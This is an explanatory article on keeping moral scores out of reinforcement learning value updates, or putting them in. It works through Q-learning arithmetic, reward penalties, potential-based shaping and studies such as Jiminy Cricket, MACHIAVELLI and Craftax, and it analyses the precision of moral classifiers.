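# Keeping ethical scores out of reinforcement learning value updates

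## Where a moral score can enter a Q-learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. Reward is a number that a designer attaches to events in the task, such as points in a game, and it often doesn't reflect whether an action was decent. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) went through the source code of 25 Infocom text adventure games and marked the morally charged events. Along walkthroughs written by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral. An agent that learns only from the game score has no incentive to avoid these actions.

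One remedy is to give every action a second number, a moral score, that measures how wrong the action is. The designer can use this score to change what the agent learns about its actions, or leave the learning alone and change only which action the agent picks. The two approaches differ by a few terms in the learning rule.

### States, actions and a small example

At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s. The environment returns a reward r and moves the agent to the next state s′. An episode runs from a starting state to a terminal state.

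The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 now if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards weighted in this way, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

Suppose a world has three states, A, B and C. The agent starts at A and can go left to B or right to C. At B it can steal, which ends the episode with reward 10, or ask, which ends it with reward 2. At C it can only work, for a reward of 6. The moral score m(s,a) is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for an acceptable one, and stealing is the only wrong action.

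| State | Action | Result | Reward | Moral score m | Task value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | go to B | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| A | right | go to C | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| B | steal | end | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | ask | end | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | work | end | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The last column lists the task values a plain Q-learning agent ends up with. Q(s,a) is the agent's learned estimate of the discounted task reward that follows from taking action a in state s. This world is small enough for the agent to store these values in a Q-table, with one entry per state-action pair.

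### The Q-learning update

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. After every step the agent holds a record of what just happened, the transition (s, a, r, s′), and uses it to change a single entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Reading it term by term:

- Q(s,a) is the old estimate for the action just taken. All other entries stay as they are.
- r is the reward that just arrived.
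- max_a′ Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry among the actions available in the next state, so it stands for the best continuation the agent knows of. The factor γ discounts it by one step. If s′ is terminal there is no continuation and this term is zero.
- r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) is the update target, the quantity towards which the estimate moves.
- η, the step size, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves. (Some texts write α for it.)

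Suppose all entries start at 0 and η is 0.5. The first theft moves Q(B,steal) from 0 to 5, the second to 7.5, the third to 8.75, and further thefts move it closer to 10. With η = 1, one theft is enough to learn the final value, because the same action always has the same result in this world.

The value of the first move takes longer to learn. In the first episode, the agent goes left and both entries at B are 0, so Q(A,left) stays at 0. The agent then steals, and the entry for stealing rises to 10. When the agent goes left again in the second episode, the maximum at B is 10, and the update to Q(A,left) uses that value. Reward information moves backwards through the table one step per episode. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the same effect on a slightly longer path, also with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1. A final reward of 1 gives the last state a value of 1 in the first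 episode, the state before it 0.9 in the second, and the one before that 0.81 in the third.

Once learning has settled, the two values at A follow from those at B and C:

Q(A,left) = 0 + 0.9 × max(10, 2) = 9

Q(A,right) = 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

An agent that always picks the highest value goes left, because 9 is greater than 5.4, and then steals, because 10 is greater than 2. The example's table includes the moral score, but the calculation doesn't use it. An agent that refused to steal would do better to go right, because going left and asking is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

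An agent that always took the action with the highest current value might never learn the value of the others. The usual fix, called ε-greedy, is to act at random with some small probability ε and take the highest-valued action otherwise. This exploration does not distort the values Q-learning learns, because the target uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent actually takes. Q-learning is therefore off-policy: it learns the value of the best policy (a policy is a way of choosing actions) while the agent follows another. In the tabular case, the values provably converge to the optimal ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

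### How SARSA differs

SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning with one term changed. In place of the maximum, it uses the value of the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. It is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random moves.

Suppose the agent has learned the values at B, goes left, and then asks while exploring. The target for Q(A,left) is 9 under Q-learning and 1.8 under SARSA. The gap narrows over many episodes because the agent mostly steals. If it acts at random one time in five, it steals in 90% of its visits to B and asks in the other 10%, so SARSA's value for going left averages 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 8.28.

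That small difference can change behaviour. In a standard textbook example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so an agent that still explores one time in ten sometimes falls off. SARSA takes the random steps into account and settles on a longer route away from the edge. If exploration fades out, both methods settle on the same route.

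The difference matters more for a moral score. A rule that stops the agent from stealing changes its policy, and SARSA's values will reflect that change even if the reward stays the same.

### From a table to a network

A table works for five entries but not for a video game, where the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that computes the values from the state, so experience in one state carries over to similar ones.

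In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such networks on seven Atari games from raw screen images. Each network took the last four frames as input and output one number per available action. The method beat all earlier approaches on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

The update target keeps the same form when a neural network replaces the table. The network has no single entry to overwrite, so the training step adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's current output. Because the target comes from the network's own estimates, training is less stable than with a table. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a common remedy called a target network, an older copy of the weights that supplies the next state's values and is refreshed only every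 thousand iterations or so. The tutorial adds that approximations of this kind break the assumptions behind the convergence proofs.

Deep Q-learning also needs a store of past experience. Mnih and colleagues kept transitions from the most recent million frames in a replay buffer and drew a random batch of 32 for each update. The agent can then learn from each transition many times, and the batches mix old and new situations instead of consisting of near-identical consecutive frames. Because an earlier version of the agent chose the actions in the old transitions, reusing them requires an off-policy method, which Q-learning is and plain SARSA is not.

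Agents for text games use the same method with one adjustment. A text game has no fixed set of actions, so a popular design, the deep reinforcement relevance network, encodes the text of the situation and the text of each candidate action separately and computes a value for the pair. It too learns from a replay buffer. A standard buffer entry contains a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, so a developer has to add any moral score.

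### Four places for the score to act

The most familiar place is the reward, r. The designer subtracts an amount p, the reward penalty, from r whenever the agent does something wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in one variant of their agent, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. The buffer then stores the reduced reward, and learning from it lowers the values of both the wrong action and the earlier actions that lead to it.

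The score can also change the update target without changing the reward. When the agent computes the target for going left, it uses the higher of the values of stealing and asking at B. If the program skips the flagged action there, the target drops from 9 to 1.8. A designer may intend this, but it can also happen by accident when the same code chooses actions and computes targets.

The third place a moral score can enter is the choice of action. The agent learns its values from task reward and uses the moral score only when comparing the available actions. This is policy shaping, which changes how the agent chooses from the learned values instead of changing the reward. The main method of Hendrycks and colleagues works this way. It subtracts a large penalty from the value of any action that a language model has classified as immoral, so the agent in effect never picks such an action when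 it has an alternative.

The last route is indirect. An agent learns from what it has done, so anything that changes its choices during training changes its data. Mnih and colleagues note that when moving left looks best, most of the training samples come from the left-hand side. In the example, an agent that never steals during training never records the reward of 10, so Q(B,steal) keeps its initial value even though the update rule contains no moral term.

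This last effect occurs only if the moral score is used during training. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained agents on game reward alone. They applied their moral classifiers only afterwards, when the trained agents chose actions, so the classifiers could not affect the training data. They class the earlier policy shaping of Hendrycks and colleagues as a training-time method because that agent learned with the shaping switched on.

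### What it means to distort a value

A moral score distorts a task value when Q stops estimating task reward. If stealing earns a task reward of 10 and the designer subtracts a penalty of p = 5, the agent learns Q(B,steal) = 5. A task reward of 5 with no penalty would give the same value, so the reward and the penalty can't be recovered from Q alone.

Researchers also change rewards for reasons unrelated to morality. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 so that one learning rate would suit all their games. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In the running example, stealing, asking and working would all earn a reward of 1, so the values would not estimate the game score.

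SARSA's value is 8.28 rather than 9 because it assumes an agent that sometimes asks, but it still includes only task reward. When two agents' values differ, it is worth checking both which rewards each value includes and whose behaviour it assumes.

Keeping the moral score out of the update removes one source of error, but a network's value estimates can still be far off for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Reinforcement Learning* describes how training can become unstable when it combines a function approximator such as a network, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and off-policy data. Deep Q-learning combines all three. The maximum over noisy estimates also tends to be too high.

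There are still good reasons to keep the moral score out of the value updates. One is that people can interpret the Q-values. If Q(B, steal) = 10 and Q(B, ask) = 2, anyone can see that the agent gives up 8 points by asking instead of stealing at B, and can weigh that loss against the wrong of stealing.

Another advantage is that the agent can reuse its task values under a different moral rule. If a second designer objects to begging as well as theft, m(B,ask) changes from 0 to 1 and the task values in the table stay the same. If the penalty were part of the reward, the agent would have to learn its values again. That is quick with five table entries, but Mujtaba and colleagues needed several hours of training for each agent and game, which is part of why they tested on ten games instead of the thirty in the benchmark's test set. They argue for applying the moral score only at the moment of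 choice largely because moral priorities differ between cultures and applications, and a trained agent is easier to adapt if it can take a new rule without retraining.

Keeping moral scores out of the values is a design choice, and for some purposes the wrong one. The value of 9 for going left is a correct estimate of task reward, but it assumes a theft, so it may mislead an agent that will not steal. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that putting the moral score in the reward has an advantage, because the reward arrives after the action, and judging whether an action was wrong sometimes requires seeing its consequences. Keeping the values free of moral scores has little benefit if nobody will read them or use them under another rule.

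## What a moral penalty in the reward does to learned values

Many designers put the moral score into the reward. A systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), describes a significant number of approaches that build ethics into the reward or the objective. Often good conduct earns an extra reward beside profit or efficiency. In other cases it earns nothing, and bad conduct costs something. The penalty version adds one term to the Q-learning update:

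Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r − p·m(s,a) + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

In the running example, only stealing has a moral score above 0, so the penalty lowers only its reward, from 10 to 10 − p.

### How the penalty spreads

Suppose the agent has already learned the task values, 10 for stealing and 9 for going left. The designer then sets p = 5, with a step size of 1. In the next episode the agent goes left and steals, and the value for stealing drops from 10 to 5. The value for going left is still 9, because the agent updated it before the theft, so the agent goes left again in the second episode. When it reaches B, the update uses the new maximum of 5, and Q(A,left) falls to 4.5. The agent steals once more, because 5 is still greater than 2. From the third episode on, it goes right.

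That took two thefts, and with a step size of 0.5 it takes five. An agent learns about a reward penalty by doing the wrong thing and receiving the penalty, which is harmless in a simulator but may do harm elsewhere.

Once learning has settled, two entries depend on p:

Q(B,steal) = 10 − p

Q(A,left) = 0.9 × max(10 − p, 2)

| p | Q(B,steal) | Q(B,ask) | Q(A,left) | Q(A,right) | Starting at A | Starting at B |
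|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 5.4 | goes left, steals | steals |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 8.55 | 5.4 | goes left, steals | steals |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.4 | goes right, works | steals |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | goes right, works | asks |

A penalty of 0.5 lowers the values but doesn't change what the agent does. (Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted the same amount in their text games, but whether 0.5 is small depends on the other rewards in the game.) With a penalty above 4, going left is worth less than 5.4, so the agent avoids B. With a penalty above 8, stealing is worth less than asking, so the agent stops stealing at B as well.

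The two thresholds differ because the agent's alternatives to theft differ. From A, it can switch to work that yields 6. From B, its only other option yields 2, so it has less reason to give up theft there.

A penalty between 4 and 8 can therefore pass a test that it should fail. If every test episode starts at A and the agent always takes its highest-valued action, a tester will see no thefts at p = 5. If the agent instead acts at random one time in five, as in the SARSA example, it goes left by accident in 10% of episodes and steals in 90% of those, so 9% of episodes contain a theft. At p = 9 the figure is 1%.

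### What the agent gains and the values lose

The benefit of including the penalty in the reward is that the agent plans around it. At p = 9, the learned value of going left is 1.8, which equals what an agent that won't steal can expect there, so the agent goes right and works. An agent that learned from task reward alone but refused to steal would still go left and end up asking.

With the penalty in the reward, Q(B,steal) no longer gives the task reward. For a single action that ends the episode, a designer who remembers p can easily recover the task reward by adding p back, as in 1 + 9 = 10. This is harder for the value one step earlier. At p = 5, adding the discounted penalty of 4.5 to Q(A,left) gives 9, the correct task value. At p = 9, the same correction gives 1.8 + 8.1 = 9.9, which is wrong because the 1.8 comes from asking, which never carried a penalty. To undo the penalty, the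 designer has to know which action the maximum picked at every later step.

The agent also has to relearn its values whenever p changes. Suppose the designer lowers p from 9 to 0.5 when the agent has already learned to go right every time. To discover that theft is worthwhile again, the agent has to go left by accident and then steal by accident, which happens in one episode in a hundred at the same rate of exploration. If it has stopped exploring, it will never find out. Raising p from 5 to 9 also causes a delay, because the entry for stealing stays at 5 until the agent next reaches B, where it will steal at least once more.

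### Shaping that leaves the ranking alone

Researchers also add rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, which can go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A moral bonus can misfire in the same way if, for example, an agent steals goods so that it can earn a reward for returning them.

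Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for terminal states, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. No loop through a series of states can then make a profit out of the shaping.

The proof, as Klassen sets it out, takes a few lines. Once learning has settled, the task values satisfy

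Q(s,a) = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

with an average over next states if the world is random. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum. This is allowed because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can't change which one has the highest value:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ [ Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ]

The two potential terms after r are F. Writing Q_F(s,a) for Q(s,a) − Φ(s) gives

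Q_F(s,a) = r + F + γ max_a′ Q_F(s′,a′)

and this is the equation for the values an agent learns from the reward r + F. Every value in state s has moved by −Φ(s), whatever the action. The ranking of the actions stays as it was.

This guarantee is a limitation for ethics. Suppose a designer wants to keep the agent away from B and sets Φ(B) = −10, leaving the other potentials at 0. Going left now brings a penalty of 9, but when the agent leaves B it receives 0 − (−10) = 10, whether it steals or asks. It learns values of 20 for stealing and 12 for asking. Its value for going left is −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9, the same as before, so it still goes left and steals. A penalty that makes an agent give up a wrong act that earns more reward therefore cannot be potential-based.

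The penalty cancels out because the potential is zero at the end of the episode. If the designer instead gave a potential of −10 to a terminal state that only theft leads to, the episode would end before the penalty could be cancelled, and the return from theft would stay 9 lower. That would deter the agent, but it would be an ordinary reward penalty written in different notation.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the shaping is equivalent to a change in initial Q-values, so it has little effect in the long run. If one learner receives F and another receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry in its Q-table, the same experiences change both tables by the same amounts. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that uses only differences between values, such as greedy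 or ε-greedy choice.

A moral potential therefore acts as a set of starting values that learning can overwrite. An agent that starts with −10 in both entries at B, and 0 elsewhere, may go left once, lower the value of that move to −9, and then keep going right. If it happened to steal on that one visit, its next random move to the left will raise the value to 9, and it will no longer avoid going left.

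An extension called look-ahead advice lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The values then shift by a different amount for each action, so the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back before comparing them. This restores the original ranking, so the agent steals again.

### Finding a penalty that is large enough

With only five table entries, it is easy to work out that p must exceed 8. For larger worlds, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proposes a procedure called ethical embedding. It starts from three separate rewards: the task reward, a zero or negative reward that punishes breaking a norm, and a zero or positive reward for praiseworthy acts. The paper calls a policy ethical if it achieves the best possible total on both moral rewards, and ethical-optimal if it also collects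 the most task reward that an ethical policy can.

The designer then looks for a weight w such that an agent maximising

task reward + w × (norm reward + praise reward)

always ends up with an ethical-optimal policy. Such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. Any unethical policy falls short of an ethical one on the moral rewards, so raising w far enough makes it the worse of the two. A finite world has finitely many deterministic policies, and the designer can take the weight that the most stubborn of them requires. Where every available policy breaks some norm, the guarantee doesn't apply.

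To find w, the algorithm first computes the policies that are best for at least one value of w. These form part of a convex hull, the outer boundary of what the agent can achieve. The algorithm then picks out the ethical-optimal policies and solves for a w at which they beat all the others from every state.

In the running example, let the norm reward be −1 for a theft, so that w equals p. In state A, working is worth 5.4 and stealing is worth 9 − 0.9w, so w must exceed 4. In state B, asking is worth 2 and stealing is worth 10 − w, so w must exceed 8. Because the condition must hold in every state, w must exceed 8 overall.

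Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried the method on a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, which costs 10 on the norm reward, or push it into a bin, which earns 10 on the praise reward. Reaching the goal earns 20, and every other step costs 1. Three policies come out as best for some weight:

| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Best when w is |
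|---|---|---|---|---|
| throws garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| obeys the norm, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| puts garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With w set above 0.7, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to take the garbage to the bin. The calculation behind that threshold compared the policies from the starting position only, so the weight can be too low for an agent that starts elsewhere. In the running example, a weight of 5 is enough to prevent stealing when the agent starts at A, but an agent that starts at B still steals.

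Ethical embedding addresses the old objection that whether a penalty works depends on the scale of the task rewards. If the theft in the example paid 20, a penalty of 9 would no longer stop it, and the algorithm would return a figure above 18. However, the algorithm needs a full model of the world, and in finding w, it already computes the policy that the agent is supposed to learn. This is useful to a designer who wants to provide a safe environment for someone else's learning agent. It is less useful for a video game or a text game, where nobody can enumerate the policies.

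*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) later adapted the guarantee to a single moral reward. The agent learns task and moral values separately and combines them with a weight. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to several values ranked by priority. In its example, a simulated autonomous vehicle behaves differently depending on how the designer orders safety, comfort and reaching its destination.

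### Penalties from blame and from human habits

So far the penalty has depended only on the action. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) makes it depend on whether the agent was to blame for what followed. In its test case, an agent can camp at a safe site for a reward of 10 or at an easier, unsafe one for 20. Camping at the unsafe site sets the forest on fire, for a reward of −100. But if the agent camps safely, a pyromaniac will burn the forest down anyway. The totals are −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping, so a plain Q-learning agent learns to camp at the unsafe site and start the fire.

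Herlau's method multiplies the penalty for the fire by a blame factor between 0 and 1. It first checks whether an event was an actual cause of the fire, which roughly means that the fire would not have happened without it in some version of events where the other causes are absent. The unsafe campfire counts as a cause even though the pyromaniac would have started a fire later. The method then estimates how much the agent's choices hastened the cause, compared with the choices that would have delayed it longest. The factor is near 1 if they hastened it a great deal.

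The agent's factor was 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Ignoring discounting, unsafe camping is now worth about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 and safe camping about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The method then runs ordinary Q-learning on the changed reward. The 50 trained agents averaged −90.008 on the original reward, against −80.000 for plain Q-learning, so they gave up about 10 points to avoid causing the fire.

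The method has the unusual effect of raising the learned value of safe camping to near 10, although the original reward totals −90, because it removes a loss that the agent could not prevent. The table of values therefore shows what the agent is answerable for, but not how the forest fares. The designer also has to supply a causal diagram, and the agent learns only which variables in the diagram it can influence.

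Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to spare the designer this work so that they could concentrate on the task. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal the person is pursuing, and combine a policy drawn from human behaviour with the one the agent learns. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues class the result as a weighted sum of task reward and ethical reward, so the arithmetic of p applies here too, and if the ethical weight is too small, the agent still learns to do wrong where that brings more reward. The assumption about human behaviour works well for small everyday courtesies but badly where a wrong is common, or where the right act, such as a rescue, is rare in the data.

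### When the average hides the bad episodes

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares four ways of adding a moral penalty to training in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and progresses to better tools. The agents learned with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-table, so the study measures how penalties affect behaviour, not Q-values. It comprised 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting.

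The clearest results come from a rule against killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. Each kill produced a moral reward of −10. The four methods used it as follows:

- A fixed penalty subtracted 10 from the reward for each kill. In some versions the episode also ended, either at the first kill or at the fourth.
- A weight sweep multiplied the −10 by weights from 0.1 to 10.
- A Lagrangian method adjusted the penalty during training until the average number of kills per episode met a budget.
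- A per-episode utility gave the agent credit for its game score only while the current episode stayed within a budget of kills.

The last of these works differently from anything in the running example. With a budget of one kill, the utility of an episode with return R and v kills is

u = σ(12 × (1.5 − v)) × R − v

where σ is the logistic function, a smooth switch between 0 and 1. At one kill the switch stands at 0.998, and at two it stands at 0.002. During training, each step's reward is the change in u. For an agent that has collected 30 points so far, the first kill costs about 1 and the second about 31. The penalty p is no longer a constant: it depends on what has already happened in the episode. The agent therefore needs to see its running totals, because the same situation calls for different actions before and after the first kill.

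The four methods were indistinguishable on average return and average violations. The agent without any penalty scored 37.1 and killed in 95% of episodes. Pushing kills close to zero lowered every method's score by 5 or 6 points. Singh and colleagues had expected the methods to perform alike, since some fixed penalty weight can also reach any given point on the trade-off boundary between the two averages.

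They then compared agents with similar average returns by looking at about 2,400 individual episodes for each. The last column gives the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes.

| Method | Return | Kills per 1,000 steps | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with more than one | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility | 34.2 | 1.7 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.6 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
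| Weight sweep (0.1) | 35.3 | 3.0 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Part of the gap between 1.04 and 2.20 reflects more killing overall, since the agent from the weight sweep killed nearly twice as often and some of its worse episodes follow from that. Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the sweep because its return was higher, but when agents face the same trade-off between return and kills, a higher return goes with more kills. The Lagrangian agent is the fairer match, and the difference there is small (1.04 against 1.14). The agent with the per-episode utility also killed at least once in more of its episodes, using its budget and then stopping.

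The gap at matched return was wider in a second dilemma, where cutting more than eight units of wood in an episode counted as a violation. The worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode utility and 3.73 under the Lagrangian. This result is less reliable because one seed collapsed and the agents had little incentive to use their budget.

The simplest method did well for a designer who wants no violations. With a fixed penalty of 10 and no early ending, the agent still killed in about 1% of episodes, at a return of 31.8. A kill was worth roughly 2.5 points of game score, so the penalty was well above the gain, much as p = 9 is in the running example. The per-episode utility is worth its extra complexity when the designer tolerates a few violations and cares how they are distributed across episodes.

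An evaluation has to show how violations are spread across episodes. An agent that kills once in each of ten episodes has the same average as one that kills ten times in one episode and never in the other nine, and a fixed penalty subtracts the same total from both. Craftax's achievement flags can't distinguish one kill from several of the same type of creature in an episode, because they register each type only once. Singh and colleagues instead counted every death, and tested all their agents in an environment where violations carried no penalty and did not end the episode. Ending episodes at the first violation would have capped each count at the number killed in that step.

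A tester also needs to know how often the agent would break the rule without a penalty. The study's third dilemma prohibited killing hostile creatures from more than five tiles away. The agent without any penalty did this only about 14 times in a million steps, so the four training methods had almost nothing to reduce.

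## Producing a moral score for each available action

An agent that uses a moral score to choose between actions needs a score for every available action before it acts. In the running example, the designer could write m(B,steal) = 1 by hand, but this isn't practical in a text game. The agent that Hendrycks and colleagues built uses a language model, GPT-2, to propose commands that might suit the scene at each step, and each new command needs a score immediately.

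### Where the scores can come from

People can supply the scores directly. For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), researchers asked people to rate 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", on a single moral scale. Collecting ratings this way is practical when the list of actions is short and fixed.

To label a whole game, annotators can mark events in its source code, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. A group of students took six months to work through more than 400,000 lines. The game then reports a moral label whenever a marked event occurs. An agent that is allowed to consult these labels while choosing an action has an oracle. Sagar explains in *Patronus*, a 2026 paper from Delft University of Technology, that the oracle scores a candidate action by the state that follows it. The score therefore reflects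 consequences, but the designer needs a way to find out where each action leads without committing to it, which a game emulator can provide but most real settings can't.

Written rules take fewer resources, and anyone can read them. A rule can refer to any fact that the program exposes. However, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) point out in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* that rules often conflict and have exceptions, and that much depends on context. In their example, taking a penny lying in the street is usually acceptable, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. A rule about picking up money would need to cover both cases.

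The remaining options use language models, either to classify actions during play or to label events beforehand.

| Source | What it judges | Context | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated environment (oracle) | the state an action leads to | yes | yes, where annotators marked them |
| Classifier given only the action | a few words | no | no |
| Classifier given scene and action | the text of both | yes | only those the text suggests |
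| Language model labelling in advance | descriptions of game events | yes | yes, if the description includes them |
| Written rules | facts the designer names | if the rule mentions it | if the program can predict them |

### A classifier that gets only the action

For their main agent, Hendrycks and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the commonsense part of the ETHICS dataset. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had built ETHICS from more than 130,000 scenarios. For the commonsense part, online workers wrote pairs of short first-person scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in only one. Longer scenarios came from Reddit. Several workers relabeled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement.

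During play, the program puts "I" before a candidate action and a full stop after it, and passes the result to the classifier, for example "I take lamp." The classifier returns a score for how immoral the action is. In 2021, it labelled 63.4% of the hard test set correctly, where guessing would get about half right. (The hard set contains examples chosen to leave few superficial cues.)

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the classifier on the games. At each step of the expert walkthroughs, they generated 100 candidate actions and compared the classifier's scores with the annotations. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen immoral action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 72.5%. Random guessing would give 50%. A second model, trained to estimate how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it, reached only 59.4%.

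Some of the error comes from a mismatch between the training data and the game. An ETHICS scenario is supposed to contain every fact the judgement depends on, but a game action such as "I take the cash." leaves out whose cash it is. The labels also mean slightly different things. ETHICS labels indicate whether the narrator clearly should not have done the action, while the game annotators marked anything with a bad aspect, even if something else could outweigh it. Killing an attacker might therefore get different labels, and the classifier would be counted wrong for applying the standard it had learned.

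*An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) found that GPT-4 did far better on the ETHICS questions than earlier models. Its performance improved further when the prompt defined the context of the judgement and included similar examples from the training set.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports high accuracy from small open models without human labels. Its method searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. On commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. These figures come from a random sample of ETHICS, so they aren't directly comparable with the 63.4% on the hard set. The dataset has also been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained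 on parts of it. A better model would still lack the fact it needs if it received only "I take the cash."

### Classifiers that also get the scene

Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which every choice carries labels for wrongs such as killing, stealing and deception. For each kind of wrong, they fine-tuned a separate copy of ModernBERT, a language model small enough to run at every step. Each classifier received the text of the scene as well as the choice. They used different games for training and testing, and dropped training examples on which the annotators had reached no consensus.

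Wrong choices are rare in these games, so Mujtaba and colleagues trained the classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative examples to keep them from labeling everything harmless. Across 15 attributes, including four for different kinds of power-seeking and one for reducing others' well-being, the classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall, which is the share of true cases that a classifier catches.

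These averages look reassuring, but most of the flags are false. Mujtaba and colleagues report nearly 100 positive examples for attributes such as killing and trespassing, against almost 20,000 negative ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the wrong choices and falsely flags 11% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,200 | 17,800 | 20,000 |

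Of the classifier's 2,290 flags, 90 (about 4%) are correct. Its accuracy is still 89%, because most choices are harmless and it passes most of those. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

The 11% is an assumption, but the published scores allow a check. Mujtaba and colleagues report F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flags that are right. Solving its formula for precision gives

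P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

For killing, this is 0.203 × 0.942 / (1.884 − 0.203) = 0.11.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 0.613 | 45% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 0.435 | 29% |
| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 0.203 | 11% |
| Trespassing | 93.5% | 96.6% | 0.134 | 7% |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 0.117 | 6% |
| Unfairness | 67.0% | 66.7% | 0.026 | 1% |

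The classifier for stealing catches nearly every theft, but about 15 of every 16 flags are false. The classifier for physical harm is much more precise, with 45% of its flags correct.

Mujtaba and colleagues accept this trade-off, arguing that missing a violation is the greater danger and that false positives only make the agent more cautious. For future work, they suggest adjusting thresholds or penalising the two kinds of error differently. They suspect that classifier errors explain why steering worked less well for killing and unfairness.

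### Setting the threshold

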